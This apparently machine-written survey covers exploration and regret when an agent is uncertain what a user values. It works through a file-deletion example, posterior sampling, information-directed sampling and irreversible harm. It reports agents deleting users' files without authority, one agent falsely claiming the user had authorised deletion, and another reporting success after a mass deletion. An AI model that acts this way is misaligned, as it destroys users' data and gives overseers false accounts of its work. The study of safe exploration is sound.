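# The cost of exploring over uncertain human values when actions have real consequences

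## The problem: acting before the user's values are known

An artificial agent that works for a person needs some account of what that person wants. In value learning, the agent infers this from the person's answers, choices, corrections or demonstrations, and acts on what it infers. The evidence is rarely complete when the work begins. An assistant that manages someone's mail, calendar or hard disk therefore acts without fully knowing what that person wants, and some of its actions amount to experiments on them. Many of these experiments do almost no harm, but a few destroy something the person cannot get back.

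Millions of people now let AI agents run commands on their own machines, where a mistake can destroy their files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing a user's files between February 2024 and March 2026. Deletion made up 39 per cent of the operations in the 207 reports that described real harm or a demonstrated attack. Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40 per cent of the cases involved a permanent loss, total or partial. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Because the sample consists of public complaints, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, and many of the failures came from ignored instructions or mangled commands rather than from doubt about the user's wishes. The reports do indicate how much damage an agent could do by guessing those wishes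 wrongly.

### Value hypotheses and the posterior

An agent can represent its uncertainty about what a person wants as a set of value hypotheses. Each is a possible description of those wants that assigns a reward (a number, higher for better) to every outcome the agent might bring about. The *value learning* page on the online forum LessWrong traces this idea to Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey objected to training an agent on one fixed reward, because maximising that reward can fail to achieve what people value. He proposed a pool of possible reward functions instead, each with a probability that depends on the agent's interactions so far. These probabilities are the agent's posterior.

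Several hypotheses about a user's values can fit a great deal of evidence. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a training set in which happy people get high ratings and suffering people low ones. Both "human happiness is good" and "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness are good" fit those data, and an agent acting on the second might build animatronic puppets. Soares concluded that a safe value learner must find the dimensions on which its data are uninformative and ask its operators about them. He expected this to be hard, because a system could spend weeks asking about dimensions such as wind patterns and elevation, and the programmers might lose interest long before it asked whether the happy figures need brains.

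### The assistant and the old files

Suppose an assistant manages a user's disk, which contains a folder of old files. The assistant assigns probability 0.9 to the user wanting the files deleted and 0.1 to the user wanting them kept. It can delete them, move them to an archive, or leave them alone. The rewards below are invented, but they follow a common pattern in which a correct deletion brings a modest gain and a wrong one does twenty times as much damage.

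| Action | User wants files deleted (0.9) | User wants files kept (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Archive | +6 | −1 | 5.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an action is its reward under each hypothesis, weighted by that hypothesis's probability. Deleting has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = 9 − 20 = −11, and archiving has an expected value of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 5.4 − 0.1 = 5.3. Doing nothing is worth 0 under either hypothesis. The assistant can also ask the user a question, which subtracts 1 from the reward for the interruption. In the simplest version of the case, the answer is always true.

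Archiving is not the best action under either hypothesis. Deleting the files scores 4 points higher if the user wants them gone, and leaving them alone scores 1 point higher if the user wants them kept. But if the agent acts without asking the user, archiving is the best choice because it does fairly well in both cases. An agent that picks one hypothesis and takes the best action under it will never archive, whether it picks the most likely hypothesis or, as in posterior sampling, draws one at random from the posterior.

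Archiving is also the best choice across a wide range of probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants the files deleted, archiving is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 1/7, and deleting is better than archiving only when p exceeds 199/203, or about 0.98. The assistant should therefore archive even when it is 97% sure that the user wants the files deleted.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that automatically generates safety tests for agents, includes a similar case. A user under time pressure wants a list of old or unused files to consider for cleanup, some of which may still matter for an audit or a project handover. The agent correctly compared the files by size, but then deleted the largest and least recently used, claiming that the user had authorised this and had asked to skip confirmation. The safe course was to return the ranked list and ask the user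 to explicitly confirm the exact files.

### Exploration and regret

The theory of learning by acting is much older than current agents. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) explains it through the example of a doctor who treats a series of patients. The doctor sees how each patient responds to the treatment given, but never how that patient would have responded to the others. Each choice therefore both treats the patient and produces data for later choices. Exploration means choosing an action partly for what it will teach, while exploitation means choosing what looks best on present knowledge.

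A learner that only exploits can get stuck. In Foster and Rakhlin's example one option always pays 1/2, while the other pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once and from then on takes whichever has the better average. One time in four the second option pays nothing on its only trial. The learner then never returns to it, and loses an average of 1/4 in every round that follows, although the better option was there all along. The usual measure of such losses is regret, the value lost compared with a reference policy, here the policy of always taking the best action:

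Regret over T rounds = Σ (R* − Rₜ), for t = 1 to T,

where R* is the average reward of the best action and Rₜ that of the action taken in round t. In the files example, archiving has a regret of 4 if the user wanted the files deleted and 1 if the user wanted them kept. Deleting has a regret of 0 or 200.

In Foster and Rakhlin's basic setting all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no single trial can lose more than 1, and a learner with enough rounds ahead can tolerate many bad ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave an early account of what happens outside such settings. A bad trial in a video game loses some score, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground, and other badly chosen actions may trap an agent in a state it cannot leave. The common methods of the time made no attempt to avoid danger, since they either tried actions at random or treated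 untried actions as promising. Amodei and colleagues thought that methods that follow one exploratory plan for a long time might do even more harm, because a consistently bad plan can be more insidious than random moves. Yet a little prior knowledge is often enough to foresee the danger. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to tell which is safer.

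Engineers often dealt with the problem by writing the danger into the program: a helicopter too close to the ground drops its plan and climbs. Amodei and colleagues thought this workable only when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all in advance. Their survey of more general routes included

- optimising for the worst case or for a low chance of disaster, in place of the average;
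- starting from expert demonstrations, which leaves less to find out by trial;
- exploring in simulation;
- exploring freely only where every mistake is recoverable or limited in harm, as a quadcopter can do high above the ground;
- taking only those risks from which a trusted policy could recover;
- checking doubtful actions with a human.

Human oversight can't always make exploration safe, because an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to check. The agent therefore has to judge for itself which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for review.

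### When the unknown is what a person wants

Amodei and colleagues placed safe exploration among the accident problems that arise even when the designer has given the agent the right objective. Their cleaning robot experiments with ways of mopping and must not put a wet mop into an electrical socket, but it doesn't know enough about sockets. The assistant with the old files may know everything about the disk and still not know whether the user wants the files. Some remedies for the robot's problem are less useful here. A simulator can't show whether the user would mind losing a file unless someone has already built a correct model of the user. Limiting trials to recoverable actions, such as archiving files instead of deleting them, carries over much better.

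The deeper difference is that the agent usually never observes the reward. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) builds this into a variant of the bandit problem, the standard model of repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. In one small example, the agent tries one option and gets an apple, worth 8, then tries another and gets a banana, worth 2. It receives these values but observes only the fruit. So it gives up its third turn to ask an expert which fruit is better, learns that apples are, and takes the first option from then on. An ordinary bandit learner would not have needed to ask, because it would have observed the 8 and the 2.

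*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) treats what each action brings about and what the person prefers as separate unknowns, and the reward depends on both. In the paper's test problem, every outcome is a 0 or a 1, and a preference parameter between 0 and 1 sets the value of a 1. Suppose some action always produces a 1. Each 1 is worth 0.9 to a person whose parameter is 0.9, but only 0.1 to a person whose parameter is 0.1. The agent observes the same outcomes in both cases, so repeating the action cannot reveal the person's parameter. Asking the person a question would help, but it carries a penalty of 1. Jeon and Van Roy define regret by the same kind of sum as above, but an agent in this position cannot estimate its regret from the outcomes alone.

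When an agent experiments to learn what a person wants, a bad trial harms the person it serves, rather than just losing the learner points as it would in a game. That person may not know that any trial took place. Medicine also puts the person being served at risk, though a doctor can usually see whether the patient got better. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Anthropic's Claude, during a routine chore, had deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The deletion was due to carelessness rather than a guess about values, but the harm still fell on the user, and it was temporary only because Dropbox had kept copies.

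People react to what an agent does, and their reactions carry information that the formal models above leave out. But an agent learns about a person's values from an action only if the person notices it and responds. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether users noticed the harm, 83 per cent of users noticed at once, 10 per cent noticed later and 8 per cent remained unaware. Most of the unnoticed cases were credential leaks that security researchers had uncovered. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably larger, since people do not report what they have not seen. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

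Silence can therefore mislead the assistant. Suppose that the assistant archives the folder, that a user who wanted the files kept has an even chance each month of missing them and objecting, and that a user who wanted them gone never objects. After one silent month, the probability that the user wanted them deleted rises from 0.9 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.947. After three, it is 0.986, above the 0.98 at which outright deletion becomes the best action for the next such folder. This reasoning is sound if the user really has been looking. But if the user has not opened the disk in that time, the silence is no evidence of what they wanted, and the assistant's added confidence comes entirely from a false assumption about the user's attention. Deleting the files at the start would have been an even worse experiment, because a complaint, the one decisive signal, would have arrived after the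 loss of 200.

### Four ways to respond

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, describes a choice between acting, gathering more information and asking for help. According to the survey, the agent must consider not only its confidence but also what another observation would require, whether it would resolve the doubt, whether the action is reversible, and what follows if the decision is wrong. Doubt that is acceptable before a reversible step may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. When the doubt is about a person's values, the agent can act on a guess, ask, hand over the choice, or hold back.

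An agent that acts on a guess chooses an action using its current posterior and learns what it can from the consequences. In the files example, the expected harm is ruinous for deletion and slight for archiving. Asking replaces that harm with a demand on the user's attention, which is small for one question but adds up over hundreds. Zhong and colleagues describe users who tire of approval prompts and end up approving everything unread or switching the prompts off. The agent still selects the action after asking, but if it hands over the choice, the user or another trusted mentor selects the action and the agent learns from the selection. This protects the user only to the extent that the mentor is available and competent. In assistance games, models in which a human and an agent share one reward function that only the human knows, the agent can weigh acting against asking and waiting within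 a single plan.

Holding back means taking a default action that the designers assume to be safe, usually doing nothing. With the old files, this gives up the 5.3 that archiving would have brought and teaches the assistant very little. The default may also be unsafe. As Amodei and colleagues noted, suddenly stopping is not a passive action for a robot carrying a heavy box. But agents also fail to hold back when doing so would have taken only a few seconds. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when not to act, the instructions went from making an archival copy of a single file to permanently deleting everything in the user's documents folder. Such an abrupt escalation strongly suggested a mistake, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and reported success.

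## Posterior sampling, optimism and information-directed sampling

The best-known rules for choosing which guess an agent acts on come from the study of bandits, where the agent sees a reward after every action. These rules have strong guarantees in that setting, but the guarantees weaken or disappear when the agent is uncertain about what a person wants.

### Three rules for exploring

Under the simplest rule, random exploration, the agent usually takes the action with the best record so far, but with a small probability ε (say 0.1) it picks an action at random. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how wasteful this is with three options that either succeed or fail. The agent has tried two of them 1,000 times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. Random exploration tests the option with 400 successes,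 which is almost certainly not the best, as often as the barely tried one, which might be.

Posterior sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson and is also called Thompson sampling. As Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, recount, Thompson wanted to find out which of two drugs was better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If the evidence so far gives one drug a probability P of being better, a share P of the next patients should get it. A good drug that had bad luck early on then stays in the trial. In general, the agent

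1. draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior;
2. takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true;
3. observes the result and updates the posterior.

Posterior sampling therefore chooses each action with probability equal to the probability that it is the best one. In the three-option example, it picks the option with 600 successes about 82 per cent of the time, the barely tried one about 18 per cent of the time, and the remaining one almost never.

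Under optimism, the agent

1. lists the hypotheses that are still plausible given the evidence;
2. scores each action by its value under whichever of them is most favourable to it;
3. takes the action with the highest score, observes the result and updates the list.

The standard version is UCB1 (UCB is short for upper confidence bound). It scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an action can score highly because it has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it, and both are good reasons to choose it.

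Foster and Rakhlin give √(AT) as the best possible growth rate for regret with A actions and T rounds. Optimism and posterior sampling both achieve this rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. The average loss per round falls roughly as √(A/T), so with three actions it is on the order of 0.1 after 300 rounds and 0.01 after 30,000. Random exploration does worse, with regret that grows as T^(2/3) even when ε is well chosen, according to *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses these rules as baselines.

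These results assume that the agent sees its rewards and that the rewards have a limited range. The UCB1 theorem quoted in *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), for example, covers rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards span a range of B, the bound is B times as large.

### What the rules do with the old files

An optimistic assistant deletes the old files, because deletion scores +10 if the user wants them gone and no other action scores as high under either hypothesis. The probability that the user wants them gone doesn't matter as long as it is high enough to count as plausible. If the assistant counts any hypothesis above 5% as plausible, it would delete the files even at a 6% chance that the user wanted this, although the expected value of deletion would be −187.4.

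With posterior sampling, the assistant draws "the user wants the files deleted" with probability 0.9 and deletes them. Otherwise it leaves them alone. The expected value is 0.9 × (−11) + 0.1 × 0 = −9.9. The draw does not depend on what the user really wants, so the probability that the assistant destroys wanted files is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Expected value | Chance of destroying wanted files |
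|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected value, no exploration | Archives | 5.3 | 0 |
| Random exploration, ε = 0.1 | Archives 93% of the time, otherwise deletes or does nothing | 4.6 | 0.003 |
| Posterior sampling | Deletes 90% of the time, otherwise does nothing | −9.9 | 0.09 |
| Optimism | Deletes | −11 | 0.1 |

The crudest rule performs best of the three because it usually archives, which happens to be the right choice. It would still destroy wanted files about once in 300 decisions.

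A single decision is a hard test for rules that accept early losses in return for later gains. Suppose instead that the user has many such folders, wants the same thing done with all of them, and complains immediately after a wrong deletion. Posterior sampling then learns what the user wants from its first deletion, and its expected regret is 21 no matter how many folders follow. An assistant that archives everything has an expected regret of 3.7 per folder, which adds up to more than 21 by the sixth folder. From then on, posterior sampling is the better policy by the usual measure, total expected regret, although one user in ten has lost a folder they wanted. Asking the user one question at the start would have reduced the total regret to 1.

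The general guarantee is very weak on this scale. Rewards in the example run from −200 to +10, a range of 210, so the bound is about 210 × √(3T), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. It takes about 9,700 folders for this bound to fall below the regret of always archiving.

For tasks that call for caution, Russo and colleagues suggest restricting the agent to actions whose expected reward is above some floor. With a floor of 0, deletion is ruled out at first, so posterior sampling archives nine times in ten and its expected value rises to about 4.8. But because the floor applies only to expected reward, deletion is allowed once the assistant is more than 95.2% sure that the user wants the files deleted. Posterior sampling then chooses deletion almost every time, even though archiving is still better until the assistant is about 98% sure.

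Tasks with many steps add another danger. Russo and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a long row of positions and doesn't know which end holds the reward. If it draws a new hypothesis at every step, it wanders back and forth and almost never reaches the reward, so it has to draw one hypothesis and follow it for the whole episode. If an assistant tidying a disk did the same, one unlucky draw would determine what it does for the entire session.

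### Why neither rule asks

Posterior sampling and optimism only take actions that might be the best, so they never archive or ask. Archiving isn't the best action under either hypothesis, and neither is asking, because an assistant that already knew what the user wanted would lose 1 by asking.

*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) shows this weakness in a small example. One of K actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action never gives more than 1/2, but the size of its reward identifies the best action. Both rules ignore the extra action because it can't be the best, and try the others one by one. With 100 actions, this means about 50 failures on average, when using the extra action once would have been enough. In a similar case in *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent must give up some reward to push a button before it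 can see what any coin is worth, and an optimistic agent never pushes it.

Jeon and Van Roy built their "bandit alignment problem" around the same difficulty. In this problem, the agent never sees its reward.

- There are N arms. Pulling arm a produces an outcome of 1 with probability φₐ and otherwise 0.
- The person has a preference θₐ for each arm. A 1 from that arm is worth θₐ to them and a 0 is worth 1 − θₐ.
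- The expected reward of an arm is therefore φₐθₐ + (1 − φₐ)(1 − θₐ), which is high when the likely outcome is the one the person prefers.
- Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can spend the round asking about it. The answer is "yes" with probability θₐ, and the reward for that round is −1.
- At the start, the agent considers every value of φ and θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Posterior sampling provably fails here. Every arm has an expected reward of at least 0 and every question has a reward of −1, so no hypothesis makes a question the best action, and posterior sampling never asks one. The outcomes gradually reveal each φ, but they carry no information about θ, whose expected value stays at 1/2. Given what the agent knows, every arm then has an expected reward of φ/2 + (1 − φ)/2 = 1/2, so the agent averages 1/2 a round whichever arms it pulls. With 16 arms, the best one typically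 has an expected reward of about 0.8, so the agent loses about 0.3 a round and its regret grows in proportion to T.

Jeon and Van Roy also state that posterior sampling would pull all the arms equally often, which isn't quite right. With more than two arms, an agent that has learned the φs will favour arms whose outcomes are nearly certain, because those arms' possible values are more spread out. The proof of linear regret doesn't depend on this claim.

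The result depends on the assumption that the agent gets no other evidence about preferences. If the agent saw the person's reactions without having to seek them out, posterior sampling could learn from them, as it does when the owner of the folders complains.

### Why exploring first is not enough

An obvious remedy is to gather information first and then use it. Jeon and Van Roy analyse an agent that chooses the most informative action for a fixed number of rounds and then always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They compare this with how companies train language models on human feedback before releasing them.

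The agent's regret grows at least in proportion to A + T, where A is the number of actions and T is the number of rounds. While exploring, the agent ignores reward and tries unpromising actions as often as promising ones, so its regret rises with the number of actions. After exploring, there is always some chance that it has settled on the wrong action. If it has, it repeats the mistake in every remaining round because it no longer explores.

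Asking at regular intervals doesn't help either. An agent that asks one question every 100 rounds loses at least T/100 over T rounds, no matter how well it already knows the person. To keep regret below linear growth, the agent must ask less and less often as it learns. But Jeon and Van Roy's result applies to an exploration phase whose length doesn't depend on T. An agent that knows T in advance can explore for longer when T is larger, and the work on paid observations discussed below shows that this can succeed.

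### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy proposed a rule that gives a price to information. For any way of choosing the next action, they define the information ratio as

Γ = (expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gained in this round).

Information here means the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For the old files, where the two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. A truthful answer reduces it to zero. Information-directed sampling works in three steps:

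1. calculate each action's expected regret and expected information;
2. find the probabilities of choosing each action that make Γ as small as possible;
3. draw an action with those probabilities, observe the result and update the posterior.

Russo and Van Roy proved that minimizing the information ratio never requires mixing more than two actions. But some randomness is necessary. In one of their examples, a familiar option succeeds half the time, while a new one succeeds either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. If a fixed rule without randomness picks the familiar option given its current beliefs, it learns nothing, so its beliefs stay the same and it picks that option forever.

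Minimising the ratio limits total regret because each round's expected regret equals √(Γ × information). Adding up the rounds and applying a standard inequality gives

Total regret ≤ √(sum of the ratios) × √(total information gained).

An agent with a low ratio therefore cannot lose much without learning a lot, and the amount it can learn is limited. In the standard bandit problem, this argument bounds expected regret by √(½AHT), where H is the agent's initial entropy about which action is best, so an agent that starts out fairly sure can expect lower regret. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) had already established similar bounds for posterior sampling.

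For the bandit alignment problem, Jeon and Van Roy showed that the total information is at most A ln(4T) and the sum of the ratios at most 33√(AT³), where A counts both arms and questions. Together these give

Regret ≤ √(33 ln(4T)) × (AT)^(3/4).

This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. But with 16 arms and 16 questions, the bound isn't useful until the agent has acted about a billion times, because before then it is larger than the greatest possible loss.

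The method did far better in simulations. Jeon and Van Roy tested it on ten randomly generated problems with 16 arms each and averaged the results. The regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly as √T, which they conjecture is its true rate. They compared it with two agents that explored first, one trying each arm and each question 100 times (3,200 rounds) and the other 500 times (16,000 rounds). Both agents accumulated heavy regret while exploring and still failed to identify the best arm in a significant number of the problems. Their regret kept growing in proportion to T.

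The proof also suggests a much simpler fix. To bound the ratio, Jeon and Van Roy imagine an agent that uses posterior sampling to pick an arm but, with a small probability of √(A/T), asks about that arm instead of pulling it. By the same argument, this agent has the same guarantee as information-directed sampling. So posterior sampling can apparently work in this problem as long as a separate mechanism makes the agent ask occasionally.

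#### Which information counts

Russo and Van Roy measure information about which action is best, while Jeon and Van Roy count information about every unknown in the environment and in the person's preferences. The difference can matter because much of what a system could learn about someone doesn't affect what it should do for them. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop always does best by showing a customer its whole range, because the customer will take their favourite product. A system that gives weight to learning the customer's full ranking will hide the favourite to find out what comes second, then hide that one too. Soares's value learner has the same fault when it spends weeks asking about wind patterns.

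In another example, a shopkeeper has room to display only a few products and doesn't know the customer's type. Posterior sampling and optimism fill the shelf with products for a single type, since that would be best if the customer were that type. Information-directed sampling displays a mixture, and with m products on the shelf it learns the customer's type about m times as fast. The mixture also has the highest expected reward at first, so in this case learning faster doesn't reduce the initial expected reward.

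Later work has applied the same idea to other ways of learning from people. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) uses it to reduce the human feedback needed to train language models. *QUIVER* (2026) chooses between kinds of question, such as comparing two options or adjusting one until it is as good as another, according to how much information each yields relative to its burden on the person answering. It treats that burden as fixed, but acknowledges that a tired person finds questions more burdensome and answers them less accurately. The constant penalty of 1 in the files example has the same weakness.

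#### Average loss and rare disasters

In the files example, information-directed sampling selects the option of asking the user. If the assistant asks first and then does what the user wants, its regret is exactly 1 under either hypothesis and it gains 0.47 bits, so the ratio of squared regret to information gained is 1/0.47, or about 2.1. Deletion has an expected regret of 20. Even if a wrong deletion always drew a complaint, and so provided as much information as a question, its ratio would be 400/0.47, or about 850. Archiving has a regret of 3.7 and provides no information if nobody reacts.

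But the ratio contains only the average loss. Deletion causes a loss of 200 for one user in ten and none for the rest, so it counts the same as an action that causes every user a loss of 20. Squaring the regret doesn't change this, because the losses are averaged first. If they were squared first, deletion would count as 0.1 × 200² = 4,000 instead of 20² = 400.

This becomes dangerous when harmful actions are the only informative ones. Suppose the assistant cannot reach the user beforehand, and the user never reacts to archiving but always reacts to a wrong deletion. The ratio is then lowest when the assistant deletes with a probability of 3.7/16.3, or about 23%, and archives the rest of the time. This is a reasonable way to reduce average regret if there are enough folders to come. But it also gives the user a 2.3% chance of losing wanted files on the first folder alone, purely so that the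 assistant might learn something. The method cannot mark a loss as irreversible harm that should be avoided even if that means giving up almost any amount of information.

### Paying to see the reward

Another line of research lets the agent act first and then decide whether to pay to find out how well it did. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that see a reward only if they pay a fixed cost c. Its examples include clinical trials, where measuring a patient's response may require an expensive test. Optimism and posterior sampling can still be used to choose the arm, but not to decide when to pay, because paying always makes the current round worse by c.

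This problem is harder than an ordinary bandit. To tell apart two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, an agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation loses at most Δ, which is small when the arms are close. With paid observations, each one loses c, for a total of about c/Δ², while choosing the wrong arm for all T rounds loses TΔ. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, at Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), which gives a loss on the order of c^(1/3)T^(2/3). With c = 1 and T = 1,000, the hardest gap is about 0.1 and the loss is about 100.

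Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, proved that no method can guarantee a lower rate of regret than this. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture a rate of √T for an agent that also incurs a cost to learn about preferences. Their conjecture is consistent with the proof because Tucker and colleagues' limit applies to the hardest problem for a given T, whereas Jeon and Van Roy average over randomly drawn problems, few of which have options so close in value.

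Krueger and colleagues point out that, when the number of rounds is known and every round offers the same choices, the best plan is to give up some reward for observations at first and then stop observing for good. An agent that decides against observing learns nothing new, so in the next round it faces the same decision with less time left to benefit. It therefore needs a good rule for when to stop. Calculating the best stopping point exactly is possible in principle but quickly becomes impractical. An agent that considers only the value of the next observation tends to stop too early, because one more data point rarely changes which arm looks best, even when twenty would. The two groups therefore devised heuristics, which Tucker and colleagues compared on problems with two arms.

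| Heuristic | When the agent pays | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mind-changing cost (Krueger and colleagues) | While enough observations to change its mind would cost less than a set multiple of the loss it expects from settling now | Did well with small gaps and short horizons, but settled early and more often on the worse arm |
| Fixed-N (Tucker and colleagues) | For a number of rounds calculated in advance from T and c | Consistent, but no better on easy problems than on hard ones |
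| Worth-it-Width (Tucker and colleagues) | Until one arm is clearly better or the possible gap is too small to matter | Saved observations on easy problems |
| Delta Max Regret (Tucker and colleagues) | Whenever one more observation would lower the upper limit on future loss by more than c | At least as good as Worth-it-Width; best with larger gaps and long horizons |

Fixed-N is close to the exploring-first strategy that Jeon and Van Roy reject. Its regret still matches the theoretical limit because the number of paid observations grows as (T/c)^(2/3), so an agent with eight times as many rounds ahead makes four times as many of them. It also uses a good bandit rule during those observations, whereas Jeon and Van Roy's agent spreads its trials evenly.

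Delta Max Regret also has the advantage of deciding case by case. Tucker and colleagues tested it on records from Yahoo's front page, where the task was to choose which of 20 articles to show each visitor. Even after subtracting a penalty for its observations, it did as well as a regression model that had access to all the data without penalty. Fixed-N made more observations than it needed and did poorly.

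In tasks with several steps, some observations are useless, however small the penalty for making them. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess. It occurs in every game whatever the player does, so knowing its value cannot improve any decision. They tried methods that estimate how useful it would be to know each state's reward and use that estimate to decide when to observe it. These did best in an environment made up mostly of unavoidable states. In a simple chain of states, they observed rewards too often, and methods that first simulated several observation strategies did better. When the penalty was large, never observing rewards also did remarkably well there. Krueger and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and the environments had at most a few dozen combinations of state and action.

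In both groups' models, the agent can accept a penalty to see a reward, but only for the action it is taking. An assistant built this way could ask whether the user minded losing the folder only after deleting it. That is acceptable for choosing news articles, where a poor choice does little harm, but with the old files the answer would come too late. Jeon and Van Roy's agent can ask about an arm without pulling it, so it can learn that an action is unwelcome before taking it. Krueger and colleagues left questions about hypothetical actions to future work.

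## Why learning guarantees fail when harm cannot be undone

The regret bounds for optimism and posterior sampling allow for early mistakes because the learner has time to make up for them. The proofs usually assume that this recovery is possible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory relies on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. They consider it unsuitable for high-stakes uses, since a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving very well later.

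### Where the proofs assume recovery

The assumption takes several forms, which look rather different when applied to the old files.

| Assumption | Why mistakes stay affordable | What it would mean for the old files |
|---|---|---|
| Limited rewards in separate rounds | A bad choice loses a fixed amount at most and leaves later choices as they were | A lost folder costs 200, and nothing else on the disk depends on it |
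| Resets between episodes | The learner starts again from the same position | Someone restores the whole disk from a backup every night |
| Every state reachable from every other | The learner can always get back to where it was | The assistant can recover any deleted file, given enough time |
| Regret measured from the current state | Losses that follow from earlier mistakes drop out of the total | After a deletion, only the handling of the remaining files counts |

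Bounded rewards don't by themselves limit the total loss from a mistake. They keep mistakes small in a bandit problem because an action taken now doesn't change what the agent can do later. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one action can shut off all later rewards, the agent can lose up to 1 in every remaining round.

Even in a bandit problem, an assistant's score can recover from a mistake while the harm remains. Suppose the assistant deletes the first folder of a user who wanted everything kept, receives a complaint, and leaves the other folders alone. It scores −200 for the first folder and 0 for each later one, while an assistant that archives everything scores −1 each time. After 200 folders their totals are equal, and from then on the assistant that deleted the folder is ahead, even though the user still doesn't have it.

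For tasks with many steps, theorists mostly use Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and changes the agent's state. Regret bounds for these processes depend on the diameter D, roughly the time needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, give √(DSAT) as the lower bound on worst-case regret with S states, A actions and T rounds. If the agent can enter a state it cannot leave, D is infinite and no useful bound remains.

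Leike and colleagues themselves studied posterior sampling in a much wider class of environments. They proved that its regret grows more slowly than T if the environment is recoverable, meaning that

sup over π of | E[V* after the best policy] − E[V* after policy π] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here the agent follows one policy or the other for the first t − 1 steps, and V* is the value of acting optimally from that point on. An agent that behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy must therefore lose almost nothing compared with one that behaved perfectly throughout. Without this assumption, worst-case regret grows in proportion to T because the agent can fall into a trap. Even an agent that fully knows its environment can fall into one if it discounts the future and accepts a quick gain that closes off larger ones.

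Recoverability is a stronger condition than it may seem. Suppose a mistake takes ten steps to repair and the agent looks about 100 steps ahead. The agent loses roughly a tenth of the value over those 100 steps, however late the mistake happens. This loss shrinks towards zero only if the agent looks further and further ahead or repairs become faster and faster.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and neither can be undone. Plaut and colleagues call this the Heaven or Hell problem. An early version appears in Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), where the agent's first output sends it to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every round, or to hell, with a reward of 0. An agent that knows which output leads to heaven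 collects a total reward of T over T rounds. Any fixed choice made without that knowledge collects nothing in one of the two possible environments.

Even if the agent chooses at random, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T. If it takes the first action with probability q, its expected regret is (1 − q)T when that action leads to heaven and qT when it leads to hell. For every q, at least one of these is T/2 or more. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about the actions until it has taken one, and by then it can't use the evidence.

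Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) shows that if any policy achieves, in the long run, the best possible average reward in every environment in a class, then so does an agent that maximises expected reward over a suitable mixture of those environments. No policy achieves this in both versions of Heaven or Hell, so a better learning rule cannot solve the problem.

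The agent needs prior knowledge or outside help. A designer might tell it which actions are catastrophic or give it one policy known to be safe, or a mentor might choose actions for it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes that the agent can reach every state from its starting point. These include states where the harm is irreversible, so the advisor has to keep the agent out of them.

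A probability is also a kind of prior knowledge, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. If the agent is 90 per cent sure which action leads to heaven, taking that action is reasonable but still leads to hell one time in ten. The assistant with the old files is in a better position because it knows that archiving does little harm whatever the user wants, and it can ask. Without those two advantages, it would face a Heaven or Hell problem over the user's values.

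### Average regret and total risk

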